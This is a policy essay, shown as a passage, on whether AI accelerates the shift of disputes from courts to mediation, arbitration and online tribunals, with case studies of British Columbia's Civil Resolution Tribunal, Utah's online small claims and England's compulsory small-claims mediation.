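# Does AI Speed the Movement of Disputes from Courts to Channels with Fewer Safeguards?

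## What courts guarantee and how disputes leave them

Dejudicialization is the movement of a class of disputes from courts to bodies or procedures outside them. The disputes may go to a government agency, a tribunal outside the judiciary, or a private company that sells mediation or arbitration. Each of these counts as an administrative channel when it settles disputes in place of a court. Governments and businesses have been moving disputes this way for decades, mostly to save time and money. AI software can now read a case file, propose a settlement and draft a ruling at low cost, which changes how much it costs to settle a dispute outside court or to start one in court.

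### One unpaid bill

An electricity company might seek $900 from a customer who says that she moved out in March and that the bill covers April to June.

If the dispute goes to court, the company, or a firm that has bought the debt, files a claim and has the papers delivered to her. She can answer the claim and show the judge her new lease. The judge is a public official with no stake in the $900, and a higher court can correct the ruling. If she does not answer, the company can ask for a default judgment, which is a ruling in its favor because she did not respond, and the judge will probably never hear about the move.

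On a mediation platform, the two sides exchange offers instead. Mediation is negotiation helped by a neutral person or system that cannot impose a result, so she can refuse to settle. The platform may suggest $450, and nobody has to establish where she was living in April. Mediation of this kind is a form of online dispute resolution (ODR), which means negotiating, mediating or deciding a dispute through an online platform, with or without AI.

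In arbitration, a private arbitrator makes a binding decision. The arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, which here is usually a clause in the contract she accepted when she opened the account. The arbitrator may well read the lease, perhaps sooner than a judge would. But the hearing is normally closed to the public, and a court will seldom reopen the result.

An agency becomes involved if the law gives a regulator power over utility bills or if the creditor is itself a public body. Some public bodies can send a demand and deduct the money from later payments without asking a judge first. A court usually becomes involved only afterwards. It may hear an appeal on a point of law, which is limited to legal errors and normally leaves findings of fact standing, or conduct judicial review, which checks whether a public decision was lawful, usually without deciding the facts again.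 Neither is likely to help the customer much if an official wrongly found that she was still living there in May.

### The seven safeguards

Each of seven safeguards protects the customer against a particular way of losing $900 that she does not owe.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it could fail over the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decision-maker | A decider who gains from one result | The company chooses the arbitration provider and sends it thousands of cases a year |
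| Notice and reasons | Losing without knowing that a case existed, or why | The papers go to the old address |
| A chance to be heard | Mistakes that only she could point out | The online form has no place for "I had moved" |
| Informed consent to the forum | Giving up the right to go to court unknowingly | The arbitration clause sits deep in the contract |
| Access to help | Losing a good case for want of knowledge | She does not know that the debt is too old to sue on |
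| Appeal | An error that stands because nobody else may look at it | The court can examine the law but not the move-out date |
| A public record | Repeated wrongs that nobody can see | Hundreds of former tenants get the same bill, and each settles in private |

How much each safeguard matters depends on the forum. A mediator cannot impose an outcome, so the protection is almost entirely consent. If someone accepts a $450 settlement because she fears the cost of a fight, no later step will detect the problem. An agency can decide her case without her consent, so notice, reasons and appeal matter most there. US constitutional law treats agencies in a similar way. Resnik's *Diffusing Disputes*, a 2015 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains that legislators may hand disputes to a forum outside the courts as long as people there receive enough process. Judges test this by weighing the private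 and public interests at stake and the risk of error when a procedure is missing. Resnik accepts new forums in principle but objects to those that nobody tests in this way.

### A shift older than AI

In the United States, the push to resolve disputes out of court grew in the early 1980s under the name alternative dispute resolution (ADR). *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) describes an early step, a 1983 change to the federal rules that made settlement an explicit purpose of judges' pretrial conferences. Congress passed ADR statutes in 1990 and 1998, and the second required federal trial courts to offer ADR programs. At first, judges sent people to a mediator after someone filed a case. *Bits and Bytes and Apps* (Rainey and Bridgesmith, 2021) describes a later trend toward ADR before filing, with an online platform as the first step and a lawsuit or arbitration as the last resort.

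England also encouraged parties to settle disputes outside court, and saving money was a major reason. Lord Woolf's 1996 review of civil justice concluded that parties should try ADR both before and after starting a case, and new procedural rules followed. Joshua Rozenberg reports in the Law Gazette that Hazel Genn, a professor of socio-legal studies at University College London, traced the policy to growing spending on the criminal courts, which led ministers to look for savings in civil justice. They diverted cases to private dispute resolution, cut down procedure and charged litigants the full cost of the courts. Few litigants chose ADR voluntarily. Judges then pressured them, in one case by refusing a winning party its costs because it would not consider mediation.

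Companies could keep disputes out of court more directly by requiring arbitration in their contracts. According to Resnik, a duty to arbitrate in the United States rested on real consent from 1925 until the mid-1980s. The Supreme Court then began to enforce clauses that consumers and employees had no chance to negotiate. By 2015, such clauses bound more than 30 million employees and 99.9 percent of subscribers to the eight major mobile phone services, often without the subscribers' knowledge.

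Crowding cannot fully explain why disputes leave the courts. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), a study by the American research and policy organization Pew Charitable Trusts, found that civil caseloads in state courts fell by more than 18 percent between 2009 and 2017. Yet in 2018 more than half of US households had at least one legal problem that could have gone to court. Pew knew of no research that had identified the cause of the decline, so arbitration clauses may or may not have played a large part, but generative AI came too late to have caused it.

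### The case against

Fiss argued that differences in wealth distort settlements. He was criticizing a view of the lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbors of roughly equal strength, in which a settlement anticipates the judge's decision at lower cost. A poorer party may be unable to gather the information needed to predict the outcome, may need money immediately and accept less than the claim is worth, or may be unable to finance the case at all. She also does not keep the legal costs she saves by settling. If a worker has a claim that is certain to bring $10,000 and a trial would cost her $4,000, an employer who knows both numbers has little reason to offer much more than $6,000.

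Fiss conceded that wealth distorts judgments as well as settlements. A judge can at least ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to take part, though Fiss expected these measures to help only a little. He also cared about people outside the case. He argued that judges hold public office to give force to the constitution and the statutes, and that a settlement takes away the chance to do so.

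Genn similarly questioned, in the 2008 Hamlyn Lectures, whether diverting cases into private dispute resolution promotes access to justice. Zander (2009) printed long extracts from the lectures in *Judging civil justice*. Genn held that civil courts are a public good because strangers can make bargains when they know a court will enforce them. Mediation depends on courts too, since few defendants would agree to mediate if nobody could sue them. A mediator doesn't judge the quality of the terms, so the outcome is, in Genn's phrase, "just about settlement". She also reported that people settle less often when they have been pressured into mediation, which is a problem for any scheme that expects compulsion to save money. Genn did accept mediation as a supplement to courts. According to a later Law Gazette report, her complaint was that the government's enthusiasm for mediation drew attention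 away from cuts to civil legal aid.

Resnik looked for arbitrations brought under the clauses in AT&T's contracts, which named the American Arbitration Association as the provider. In the association's records, she found 134 individual claims against the company between July 2009 and June 2014, or about 27 a year, while AT&T's wireless customers grew from 85 million to 120 million. Her count excludes 1,149 claims that one law firm filed in an effort to build something like a class action. The federal government's lawsuits against AT&T alleged systematic overcharging and inadequate refunds, so it is hard to explain the low number of claims only by customers being content or getting refunds over the phone.

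Individuals rarely take such matters to court either. Resnik cites the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which found only about 1,100 individual federal cases a year across five consumer markets. The clauses mainly take away the class action, in which many people with small claims sue together. By the bureau's count, federal class settlements approved between 2008 and 2012 brought $2.7 billion in payments or other relief to at least 160 million consumers of financial services. Where a clause blocks class actions, most of the disputes are not pursued in any forum. *Arbitration as Wealth Transfer* (2017) reaches the same conclusion and adds that businesses can thereby avoid whole areas of law.

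Other critics examined how informality affects people with less power. Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985), in *Fairness and Formality*, drew on social science research to argue that ADR is likely to increase the risk of prejudice, especially against disempowered disputants. They also proposed ways to reduce that risk while keeping ADR fast and inexpensive. Grillo (1991), in *The Mediation Alternative*, examined mandatory mediation in custody disputes. Its advocates had promised women more control over the process, but Grillo found that mediators often took control away by discouraging parents from talking about principles or showing anger.

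Craver (2017), in *Do Alternative Dispute Resolution Procedures Disadvantage Women and Minorities?*, replied that stereotypes also influence judges and jurors, and that well-prepared women and members of minorities can get good terms in ADR. Adjudication is therefore not clearly better for them. The reply has some force, but it depends heavily on the party being well prepared, so it applies much better to a person with a lawyer than to a self-represented party, who conducts a case without one.

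### The case for

Supporters of the shift point to people who never reach a judge. Rainey and Bridgesmith cite a 2017 report by the Legal Services Corporation, an American legal aid body, which found that low-income Americans received inadequate or no legal help with 86 percent of their civil legal problems. Without a platform, many of them would have no help at all. Rainey and Bridgesmith also quote Richard Susskind, the best-known advocate of online courts, who argues that online dispute resolution can be robust and yet "radically less expensive". He expects later generations, who have worked and socialized online all their lives, to find it more natural than a conventional court.

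Colin Rule, another ODR advocate, has proposed a sequence of five stages: diagnosis, negotiation, mediation, evaluation and appeal. For the electricity bill, a diagnosis tool might first tell the customer what a departing tenant owes. She and the company would then trade offers online, and a human or automated mediator would step in if they could not agree. Only the last two stages resemble a court. The design keeps every safeguard on paper, but much depends in practice on whether people with a good case and little patience ever reach evaluation.

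Another argument for resolving disputes outside court is that it may better suit what the parties want. *Alternative Dispute Resolution and the Civil Courts* defends a broader idea of justice that includes autonomy, dialogue and flexible outcomes as well as the determination of rights at trial. A customer who owes the $900 may care more about paying in installments than about a ruling. In *Mandatory Mediation and the Rule of Law*, Bartlet accepts that voluntary mediation can widen access to justice but opposes making it compulsory, because he thinks compulsion obstructs the right to go to court and stifles the development of precedent.

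Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called technology a "fourth party" that joins the two disputants and the human neutral and actively helps them toward a fair solution. Casarosa, in *Access to (digital) justice*, describes this idea and points out that the promised convenience assumes an average user. She gives the example of a visually impaired man who has a defective coffee machine and whose retailer's platform offers no format he can read. Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Vanishing Third Party*, examines the next stage, in which AI and large language models (software trained on huge amounts of text) begin to do the human neutral's work. She says the effects on efficiency, fairness and legitimacy still need theory and research, so even a specialist in online dispute resolution does not regard the benefits as proven.

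A court can put its own procedure online and keep a judge as the final step, so online dispute resolution (ODR) does not necessarily involve dejudicialization. The National Center for State Courts, an American research body, uses the term "court-related ODR" only for programs that the judicial branch hosts or supports.

### What courts do for people in debt

All of these arguments compare the alternative with a court, and the comparison depends on which court is meant. The kind of judge Fiss describes, who asks questions and calls witnesses, is rare in American debt cases. Pew estimates that creditors and debt buyers filed at least 2 million debt suits in 2022, and perhaps as many as 4.7 million. The range is wide because courts leave many civil cases unclassified. In three states with available data, about half of debt suits have historically been for less than $2,000.

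Most debt suits end without anyone examining the facts. Pew Charitable Trusts (2020) found that courts resolved more than 70 percent of debt suits by default judgment over the preceding decade in the places that had data. Pew (2024) gave a range of 60 to 70 percent for the jurisdictions where it had worked on debt cases. No national rate exists because few states report the data. In 2018, only two published any figures on default judgments in debt cases.

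Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that less than 4 percent of people sued for debt have a lawyer. Nearly all the companies suing them have one. The 4 percent figure is the lowest of Pew's general estimates, down from less than 10 percent in the 2020 study.

Some people sued over a debt don't respond because the papers never arrive, or because the papers name a debt buyer they have never heard of. Some states also require a formal written answer and charge a fee to file it. In Oregon, only 4 percent of those sued formally took part. Defendants who do appear may still not know what to say. Every state sets a time limit for suing on a debt, but the defendant generally has to raise it, and a court can enter judgment on an expired debt if no one objects. Research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests that court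 officials may not review claims thoroughly even where the law requires it.

Lawyers seem to make a large difference. In Utah, 53 percent of defendants with a lawyer won their cases, against 19 percent of those without. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* examined 190,085 completed cases from 2020 to 2022 and associated having a lawyer with a 91.1 percent lower likelihood of default judgment. But part of the gap must come from who gets a lawyer, because someone who has hired one has, almost by definition, already responded to the suit, and people with good defenses may be likelier to look for one.

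A default has lasting effects. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) notes that in 35 states and Washington, D.C., a debt judgment can follow a person for at least ten years. A woman in Michigan lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed. Consenting to terms is sometimes no better than defaulting. One widower unwittingly agreed to give a hospital $23,000 from the eventual sale of his house.

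So a debtor in court formally has most of the seven safeguards but often uses none of them. A platform that got half of all debtors to respond would do better than many American courts at giving debtors a chance to be heard, even if it lacked other safeguards. Resnik grants much of this, and cites a study of 4,400 suits by debt buyers in Maryland that uses the label "junk justice". But she still defends the value of the public record. Researchers could count the Maryland defaults because courts must keep files and let people see them, while private providers often don't have to.

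### How AI could speed the shift, or reverse it

The effect of AI depends partly on the kind. Rule-based automation is software that applies fixed rules or formulas written by people. It can add interest to a debt, or request a default judgment on the day a deadline passes. A wrong formula makes the same mistake in every case that uses it, so one successful challenge can expose thousands of errors. Generative AI produces new text, such as a summary or a draft ruling. A language model may misread one lease and get the next one right, so someone has to check each file for errors. This makes human review, in which a person checks an automated output before it takes effect, matter more for generative AI.

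AI could speed dejudicialization by making decisions outside court cheaper. If a provider can resolve a $900 dispute for $20 instead of $300, a company has more reason to write the provider into its contracts, and a government has more reason to take the whole class of disputes away from judges. The order of events is a fair test of whether automation caused a move. If a legislature moved the disputes years before anyone bought the software, automation did not cause the move, though it may have shaped what followed.

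AI can also push disputes out of court by overloading the courts. It makes claims cheaper to prepare, so more of them arrive, and officials send cases elsewhere to relieve the pressure. The National Center for State Courts has suggested that AI explains part of the recent rise in American contract filings, a category that can include debt suits. That is plausible, but the center dates the rise from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Experts who spoke to the Boston broadcaster GBH (2026) pointed to the end of pandemic relief, the lending practices of the largest creditors and an aggressive push by debt buyers and banks. Overload also moves disputes out of court only if officials choose to divert cases rather than hire judges or simplify procedure.

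Appeals can also create this pressure. If an agency issues 10,000 decisions a year and 5 percent are appealed, the appeal body receives 500 cases. If software raises the agency's output to 50,000 decisions and nothing else changes, the appeal body receives 2,500. The resulting backlog can prompt proposals to narrow the right of appeal or to move appeals from judges to a cheaper body.

AI could also have the opposite effect by making courts cheaper or easier to reach. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with two Stanford centers on AI that helps staff review the documents in debt claims. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, people using it in preliminary evaluations made 53 percent fewer errors and spent 33 percent less time than people reviewing without it. Those figures cover only document review and do not yet show that fewer people lose cases they should have won, but unchecked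 paperwork is one way debt courts now fail. A chatbot that explains the court papers and helps a defendant write an answer could turn a default into a contested case. But each answer gives the court more work, which can add to the backlog that pushes other cases out.

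## Online tribunals for small claims in British Columbia and Utah

In June 2017, British Columbia moved most small claims of up to $5,000 from its Provincial Court to the Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT), an online body outside the judiciary. Utah began moving small claims online a year later but kept them in its courts. A defendant in either place may have to answer a claim through a website, but an unsettled claim goes to a judge only in Utah.

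Generative AI cannot have caused British Columbia to create its online tribunal, which opened more than six years before ChatGPT was released. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *About the CRT*, the provincial government promised in 2011 to give people alternatives to court, and the law creating the tribunal followed in May 2012. The tribunal opened in July 2016 with disputes over strata property, the local term for condominiums.

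British Columbia's legislature moved the disputes to the tribunal, and it planned for simpler automation from the beginning. The *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* (2012) includes the use of "electronic communication tools" in the tribunal's mandate, and its definition of these tools covers programs that respond to people "without review by an individual" at the time.

### From a questionnaire to a ruling

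Suppose the electricity company with the $900 bill brings its claim in British Columbia. An employee starts with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire on the tribunal's website. The employee answers simple questions, and the tool sorts the problem into a category and offers legal information and template letters. Anyone who still wants to file a claim gets the right application form. The Solution Explorer uses rule-based automation, and the tribunal's vice chairs review and approve its content.

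The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 35,146 uses of the Solution Explorer in the year to March 2025. Only 25 percent led to a claim, which the tribunal takes as a sign that many people resolved their disputes on their own. That reading is generous, because the percentage matches the year's 8,806 applications divided by the number of sessions. The sessions are anonymous, so the tribunal cannot track what happened to users. Some surely settled, but others may have given up, come back for a second session or only been curious.

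The company must then serve the customer with notice of the dispute. She can respond online for free. If she does, the two sides can first negotiate on a confidential platform. If that fails, a human case manager on the tribunal's staff tries to bring them to an agreement. The case manager may also offer a neutral evaluation of the claim and, if both sides agree, may decide it. A tribunal member can turn a settlement into an enforceable order. The tribunal usually refunds application and response fees when people settle at these stages, which gives them a small financial reason to settle.

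A claim that does not settle goes to a tribunal member. The customer uploads her new lease and her arguments. The member usually decides from the documents alone but holds a video hearing in some cases. The decision binds both sides, and a court can enforce it like one of its own orders.

Most final decisions appear on the tribunal's website and on CanLII, a free legal database. This is a much better public record than private arbitration offers, but the tribunal does not count default decisions or consent orders as final decisions. If a company won hundreds of unanswered claims, the published rulings would therefore contain little evidence of it.

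### No choice of forum, and usually no lawyer

The tribunal can hear strata disputes of any amount and small claims of up to $5,000. It also hears disputes within societies and cooperative associations, several kinds of car accident claims, and claims about intimate images shared without consent. The legislature has kept adding to the list. In March 2025 it let the tribunal decide small claims over breaches of the province's main consumer protection law. A year later, the maximum award for intimate-image damages rose from $5,000 to $75,000.

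The parties have almost no say in the choice of forum. The act directs courts to stay or dismiss certain cases that belong at the tribunal, unless the interests of justice and fairness call for a court. A person with a $3,000 claim therefore generally has to start at the tribunal, and the other party has to answer there. They have no more real choice than people bound by an arbitration clause hidden in a contract, although here the requirement comes from the act.

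They also have to represent themselves in most cases. AHBL's *CRT 101*, a law firm's guide, explains that parties outside motor vehicle disputes cannot have a lawyer unless the tribunal gives permission. The act also exempts intimate-image claims. In American debt courts, where nearly every company has a lawyer and almost no defendant does, a rule like this would take away much of the company's advantage. The company would keep some of it, because an employee who files a hundred claims a year learns which documents persuade a tribunal member, while the customer is doing this for the first time.

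In a 2024 case, a strata corporation said that an owner had altered the corporation's property without permission. The owner replied that the president of the strata council had approved the work. The tribunal decided the conflict on paper in favor of the strata, but the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's superior trial court, set the decision aside. It held that when the law makes people represent themselves, the tribunal must actively consider whether the procedure is good enough to get at the truth, which may mean an oral hearing even if neither side has asked for one.

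But later that year, the same court declined to go further. A contractor complained that a homeowner had refused to let his expert inspect a repaired ceiling that the homeowner's own expert had seen. The court found that the contractor could have asked the tribunal to order an inspection but never did. A lawyer would probably have known to ask. The court would not require the tribunal to take steps like ordering an inspection on its own initiative, partly because the tribunal's mandate is to be fast and informal.

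### How the second hearing disappeared

For several years, a party who lost a small claim at the Civil Resolution Tribunal could start again before a judge. The tribunal explained at the time that an unhappy party could pay a fee and file a notice of objection, even against a default decision, and the dispute could then go to the Provincial Court. According to a notice from the Provincial Court of British Columbia (2024), parties who had taken part in facilitation then got a date for a trial conference, while those who had not went to a settlement conference first.

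In March 2022, the government introduced a bill to replace this process, which could lead to a complete rehearing, with judicial review in the Supreme Court (Burns, 2022, *B.C. proposes amendments to small claims, child support legislation*). The Legislative Assembly passed the bill at third reading later that month (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, 2022).

Parties can therefore no longer have a small claim reheard in court. Pushor Mitchell's *I Want To Dispute A Civil Resolution Tribunal Decision*, another law firm's guide, warns that judicial review is not a rehearing. A Provincial Court judge could once have looked at the electricity customer's lease afresh, but a Supreme Court judge normally will not. Even if the customer wins there, the court may send the dispute back to the tribunal.

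Judicial review corrects some errors. In one case, the tribunal ruled that an inflatable hot tub on a rooftop balcony was "patio furniture" under a strata bylaw, partly because the tub was easy to move. A Supreme Court judge let that ruling stand, but in 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed and substituted its own answer. However, this dispute was over the meaning of words, and a strata corporation had the means to pursue it through two levels of court.

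Small claims rarely reach judicial review. In 2024/2025, the tribunal counted 18 applications for judicial review of small claims decisions. It issued 1,081 final decisions and 1,044 default or non-compliance decisions in small claims that year. Some of the 18 applications probably concern earlier rulings, but the rate is roughly 1 per 100 decisions. Satisfaction with the results could explain part of this. So could the amounts at stake, since someone who has lost $900 has little reason to take the case to the Supreme Court.

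A party who never responded can also ask the tribunal to cancel the default. The tribunal approved 73 of the 83 requests it decided in 2024/2025, generally because the respondent had not received the notice. This protection is valuable for people who find out in time, but 83 requests is a small number compared with about 1,100 default and non-compliance decisions across all types of claims.

### The challenge over car accidents

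The hardest fight over the tribunal's powers concerned people hurt in car accidents. For accidents from April 2019 onward, only the tribunal could classify an injury as minor. BC Injury Law's *BC Court Of Appeal Splits on Civil Resolution Tribunal Constitutionality* explains that this classification triggered a presumption that the damages were below $50,000. Unless someone rebutted the presumption, the tribunal would normally decide who was at fault and how much the injured person should get. The Supreme Court had to stay or dismiss such a case unless doing so would be contrary to justice and fairness.

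Independence mattered more in these disputes than in a quarrel between neighbors, because the party that pays is typically the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia (ICBC), which the province owns. The provincial cabinet appoints the tribunal's members for renewable terms of up to five years, and the government sets the tribunal's budget. This gives a claimant reason to care whether a judge, who does not need reappointment, is available, though it does not show that members favor the insurer.

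The Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia and several injured people challenged the scheme under section 96 of the Constitution Act, 1867. Section 96 is about the appointment of superior court judges, but Canadian courts read it as limiting how much of those judges' work a province can give to other bodies. The trial court agreed with the challengers in 2021 and declared the provisions of no force or effect.

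A divided Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in May 2022. The government had argued that the trial judge misjudged what superior and inferior courts each did at Confederation in 1867. According to Castanet's *Moving some ICBC matters to tribunal acceptable top court rules*, Chief Justice Bauman accepted that various courts had historically shared personal injury cases. On that view, the province was not taking away a power exclusive to the superior courts. The Supreme Court also kept a supervisory role, since it could keep a case in the interests of justice and review the tribunal's rulings on liability and damages on roughly the standard an appeal court uses.

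The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on an application for leave to appeal in December 2022 and closed its file the next month, so the Court of Appeal's decision is final. Under that decision's reasoning, section 96 probably does little for people in ordinary small claims, because it protects the role of superior courts and lower courts have long handled those claims. A claimant who wants a lawyer or a rehearing would need some other legal ground.

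The minor-injury cases are running out because accidents from May 2021 onward come under a different compensation system. Of the 980 motor vehicle injury claims the tribunal closed in 2024/2025, 91 percent ended in agreement or withdrawal and 7 percent in a final decision.

### Who takes part, who defaults and who waits

Small claims look quite different from the tribunal's other work. The Civil Resolution Tribunal gives these results for the year to March 2025:

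| Type of claim | Closed | Agreed or withdrawn | Default or non-compliance | Final decision | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | 4,715 | 47% | 22% | 23% | 250 |
| Strata | 751 | 54% | 4% | 35% | 352 |
| Motor vehicle injury | 980 | 91% | under 1% | 7% | 378 |
| Accident benefits | 144 | 52% | 5% | 35% | 349 |
| Intimate images | 148 | 29% | 1% | 69% | 58 |

The share of the Canadian tribunal's small claims ending in default or non-compliance fell from 39 percent in 2018/2019 to 22 percent, which is progress on paper. The 22 percent figure is far below the 60 to 70 percent default rates that Pew found in American debt courts, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Canadian figure covers every kind of small claim, including those brought by individuals against businesses, and its denominator includes claims that the applicant withdrew or the tribunal refused.

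The results look less favorable among small claims that a tribunal member decided, since nearly half of those decisions (1,044 of about 2,125) were for default or non-compliance. In almost all of these cases, the respondent presumably never answered. The tribunal then generally assumes that the respondent is liable, much as an American court does.

It is also uncertain whether the improvement has lasted. A 2026 monthly report from the Civil Resolution Tribunal shows that 190 of the 548 small claims closed that month, or 35 percent, ended in default or non-compliance. That month may have been unusual, especially if staff were working through a batch of old files.

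The same report lists 232 small claims as withdrawn and only 22 as resolved by agreement. The tribunal notes that many people withdraw a claim after settling it privately. But applicants also withdraw because they are tired of waiting, and the figures do not separate these two groups. The increase in disputes ending by consent or withdrawal, from 33 percent in 2018/2019 to 54 percent in the annual report, is therefore weak evidence that people are reaching more agreements.

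The average time to close a dispute at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) rose from 150 days in 2022/2023 to 277 days two years later. These averages include early settlements and defaults, so they understate the wait for a ruling. In *CRT Wait Times and What You Can Do*, the tribunal's chair, Lopez, tells parties that a typical small claim can take about two years to reach a final decision. That includes about six months waiting for a tribunal member after both sides have submitted everything. She blames a rise in claims that funding has not matched, and advises people that settling is usually the fastest and cheapest way to resolve a dispute. Her advice is sound, but it adds to the pressure to settle that worried Fiss.

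Surveys suggest that users are fairly happy apart from the delays. In 2024/2025, 80 percent of respondents said the tribunal treated them fairly throughout, and 75 percent would recommend it, down from 82 percent a year earlier. Only 51 percent thought it had handled their dispute in a timely manner.

Those answers come from 487 of about 11,000 people invited, or 4 percent. Applicants made up 71 percent of them and respondents only 20 percent, which is fewer than 100 people. About seven in ten had a college or university degree, and 94 percent spoke mostly English. The survey probably gives a decent idea of what educated people who bring claims think. The people most at risk are respondents with poor English who ignore a message from an unfamiliar tribunal, and the survey provides very little information about them.

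The Civil Resolution Tribunal tries to reach such people by offering telephone interpretation, simple fee waivers, service by mail or phone, and in-person help at 65 government offices. Yet over 99 percent of participants used the online services in 2024/2025. Nearly everyone may prefer them, or people who would need the other routes may tend not to participate. The published data do not include respondents' income or outcomes by language, and there is no matched group of claims that stayed in the Provincial Court, so nobody can tell from these data whether weaker parties do better than they would have before a judge.

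### Rising claims, and the tribunal's rules on AI

The number of new disputes grew by 66 percent between 2021/2022 and 2024/2025, from 5,309 to 8,806. AI that helps people write claims does not explain this growth well, because more than half of it had occurred by March 2023, when ChatGPT was about four months old. Motor vehicle injury claims account for nearly a third of the total growth, and intimate-image claims, which did not exist at the start of the period, also added to it. Small claims rose by 37 percent, and AI may have contributed to the later part of that increase.

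The tribunal will probably receive more claims. Singh (2026), in *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*, reports that the Court of Appeal has allowed passengers to seek standard compensation for disrupted flights at the tribunal and to assign those claims to third parties. A company could collect many small claims and prepare them with software. That might help passengers who would not have claimed on their own, but it might also lengthen the queue for everyone else.

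Parties are using chatbots. In a February 2025 case, a couple who wanted approval for alterations to their condominium cited ten court decisions and gave a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot as the source. CTV News' *Court rulings referenced in B.C. condo dispute were AI generated* reports that the tribunal member found nine of the ten did not exist. People who cannot normally bring a lawyer have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot, but they are also likely to have trouble noticing when a case it cites is not real.

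The tribunal responded with rules that took effect in February 2026. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *New CRT Rules Effective February 1, 2026* (2026), participants may not cite cases or legislation that do not exist or submit fake evidence, including evidence created or altered by AI. They may still use AI for research, but the tribunal's *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?* advises against relying on it for legal information. It also warns that a party who files false material may have to pay the other side's legal expenses and compensate them for their time.

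These rules concern what parties file and do not limit how the tribunal might use AI. For now, named members make its decisions, and most of its spending goes to staff. Salaries and benefits took up $12.2 million of its $14.6 million in expenses in 2024/2025. Each closed dispute cost $2,109 on average, slightly less than the $2,164 of three years earlier. The online process has saved people travel and legal fees, but it has not made rulings cheap to produce. The tribunal had 8,044 open disputes in March 2025 and its budget is not keeping up, so it has a strong incentive to let software do more of the work.

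### Utah keeps the judge

Utah's courts began their own experiment in September 2018 in West Valley City, a suburb of Salt Lake City. A plaintiff still filed a small claim in the local justice court. The defendant then had to register on the court's platform within 14 days of receiving the papers, or the plaintiff could ask for a default judgment. Once both were online, they exchanged messages and documents, and a trained human facilitator joined the conversation to help them settle. People who could not reasonably use the platform could ask the court to excuse them.

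If the parties did not agree, the case went to trial in the same court. Utah law also lets the loser of a small claims case ask a district court for a new trial. British Columbia abolished a similar right in 2022. The Utah program is therefore online dispute resolution without dejudicialization. Its design did not include AI either. The platform carried messages between people, who did the persuading and deciding themselves.

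The design still gives defendants one more way to lose by default. Someone who would have turned up at the courthouse on the day of a hearing must now understand the papers, find the website and create an account within two weeks of being served. This is easier than going to court for a worker who can't take a day off, but it may be harder for someone without reliable internet access. The overall default rate combines both groups, so it could hide an increase in defaults among people without reliable access.

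Participation is also an incomplete measure of fairness in both places. A defendant who logs on and agrees to pay a debt in full, not knowing that it is too old to sue on, counts as having taken part and settled. To know whether she was better off, an evaluator would have to look at the claim, what she could have argued and how much she paid.

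## Pre-court mediation and digital justice in England and Wales

The civil courts of England and Wales, like Utah's, keep a judge available for small claims that do not settle. But since 2024 they have required most parties to speak to a mediator before a hearing. The head of civil justice also wants people to resolve far more disputes online before anyone files a claim, and he expects machines to decide some of the cases that remain.

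### An hour on the telephone

English judges long accepted that they could not force parties to try to settle. The Court of Appeal changed this in 2023 in *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil Borough Council*. According to *Compulsory mediation*, an article by the law firm Burness Paull, the court held that judges may pause a case so that the parties can try mediation or another alternative to a hearing. The pause must not impair the claimant's right to a judicial hearing and must be proportionate to the aim of settling the dispute fairly.

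The government was already planning to make mediation a routine step. The Ministry of Justice's *Increasing the use of mediation in the civil justice system* (2023) set out a policy for small claims in the County Court, generally those under £10,000. A pilot began in May 2024 with some money claims. According to LexLaw's *Compulsory mediation for small claims in England and Wales*, it expanded that November to Online Civil Money Claims, the courts' website for such cases. Personal injury claims remain outside the pilot.

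Suppose the electricity company sued its former customer for £900 in England. Both sides would fill in a questionnaire, and the court would pause the claim and refer them to a free one-hour appointment with a mediator from HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts. Another law firm's guide, Anthony Collins' *Small claims mandatory mediation pilot*, explains that the mediator calls each side separately, usually two or three times within the hour. Any settlement they reach, say for £450, binds them both. If they don't settle, they go to a hearing, where neither side may mention the discussions.

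AI did not cause this change. HMCTS began testing opt-out mediation in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT's release, for people who had made online claims without a lawyer. The compulsory scheme also relies on human mediators, and HMCTS's *Preparing for the requirement to mediate in small claims* (2024) reports that the agency recruited and trained 39 more. The ministry aimed partly to save court time, and estimated that greater use of mediation could free up to 5,000 sitting days a year, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ministry of Justice to introduce mandated referral to mediation for civil claims*.

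### How many cases settle

Justice minister Sarah Sackman (2026) reported in *Mediation*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that courts referred 81,206 cases between August 2024 and August 2025. Mediators held 56,268 appointments, and 19,536 of these produced a settlement. Sackman gave the settlement rate as about 35 percent, which is correct as a share of appointments held. Settlements amounted to 24 percent of all referrals.

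Nearly 25,000 referrals, or 31 percent, did not lead to a mediation in that period. Some of these people must have missed their appointments, but Sackman did not say how many. Others may have settled first or still been waiting for a call. Fuller, Allchorne and colleagues (2026), lawyers at a firm that handles motor claims for defendants, DAC Beachcroft, describe both situations in *Compulsory small claims mediation update*. They report waits of six to eight weeks for most appointments. Only about 25 percent of their own vehicle hire and damage cases settle during the call, even though the defendant accepts liability and the two sides dispute only the amount.

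The number of settlements is also higher than the number of hearings avoided, because some of these cases would have settled anyway. The ministry predicted in its impact assessment that there would be 15 to 55 percent fewer hearings, a range so wide that the actual figure would probably fall within it. Sackman promised a formal evaluation for the summer of 2026. To measure fairness as well as speed, it would have to compare the settlements with what judges award in similar cases.

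### Pressure and poor settlements

People have to attend but do not have to settle. HMCTS tells them there is "no pressure to settle" and that a judge will hear the case if they cannot agree. In practice, about 65 percent of the appointments ended without a settlement.

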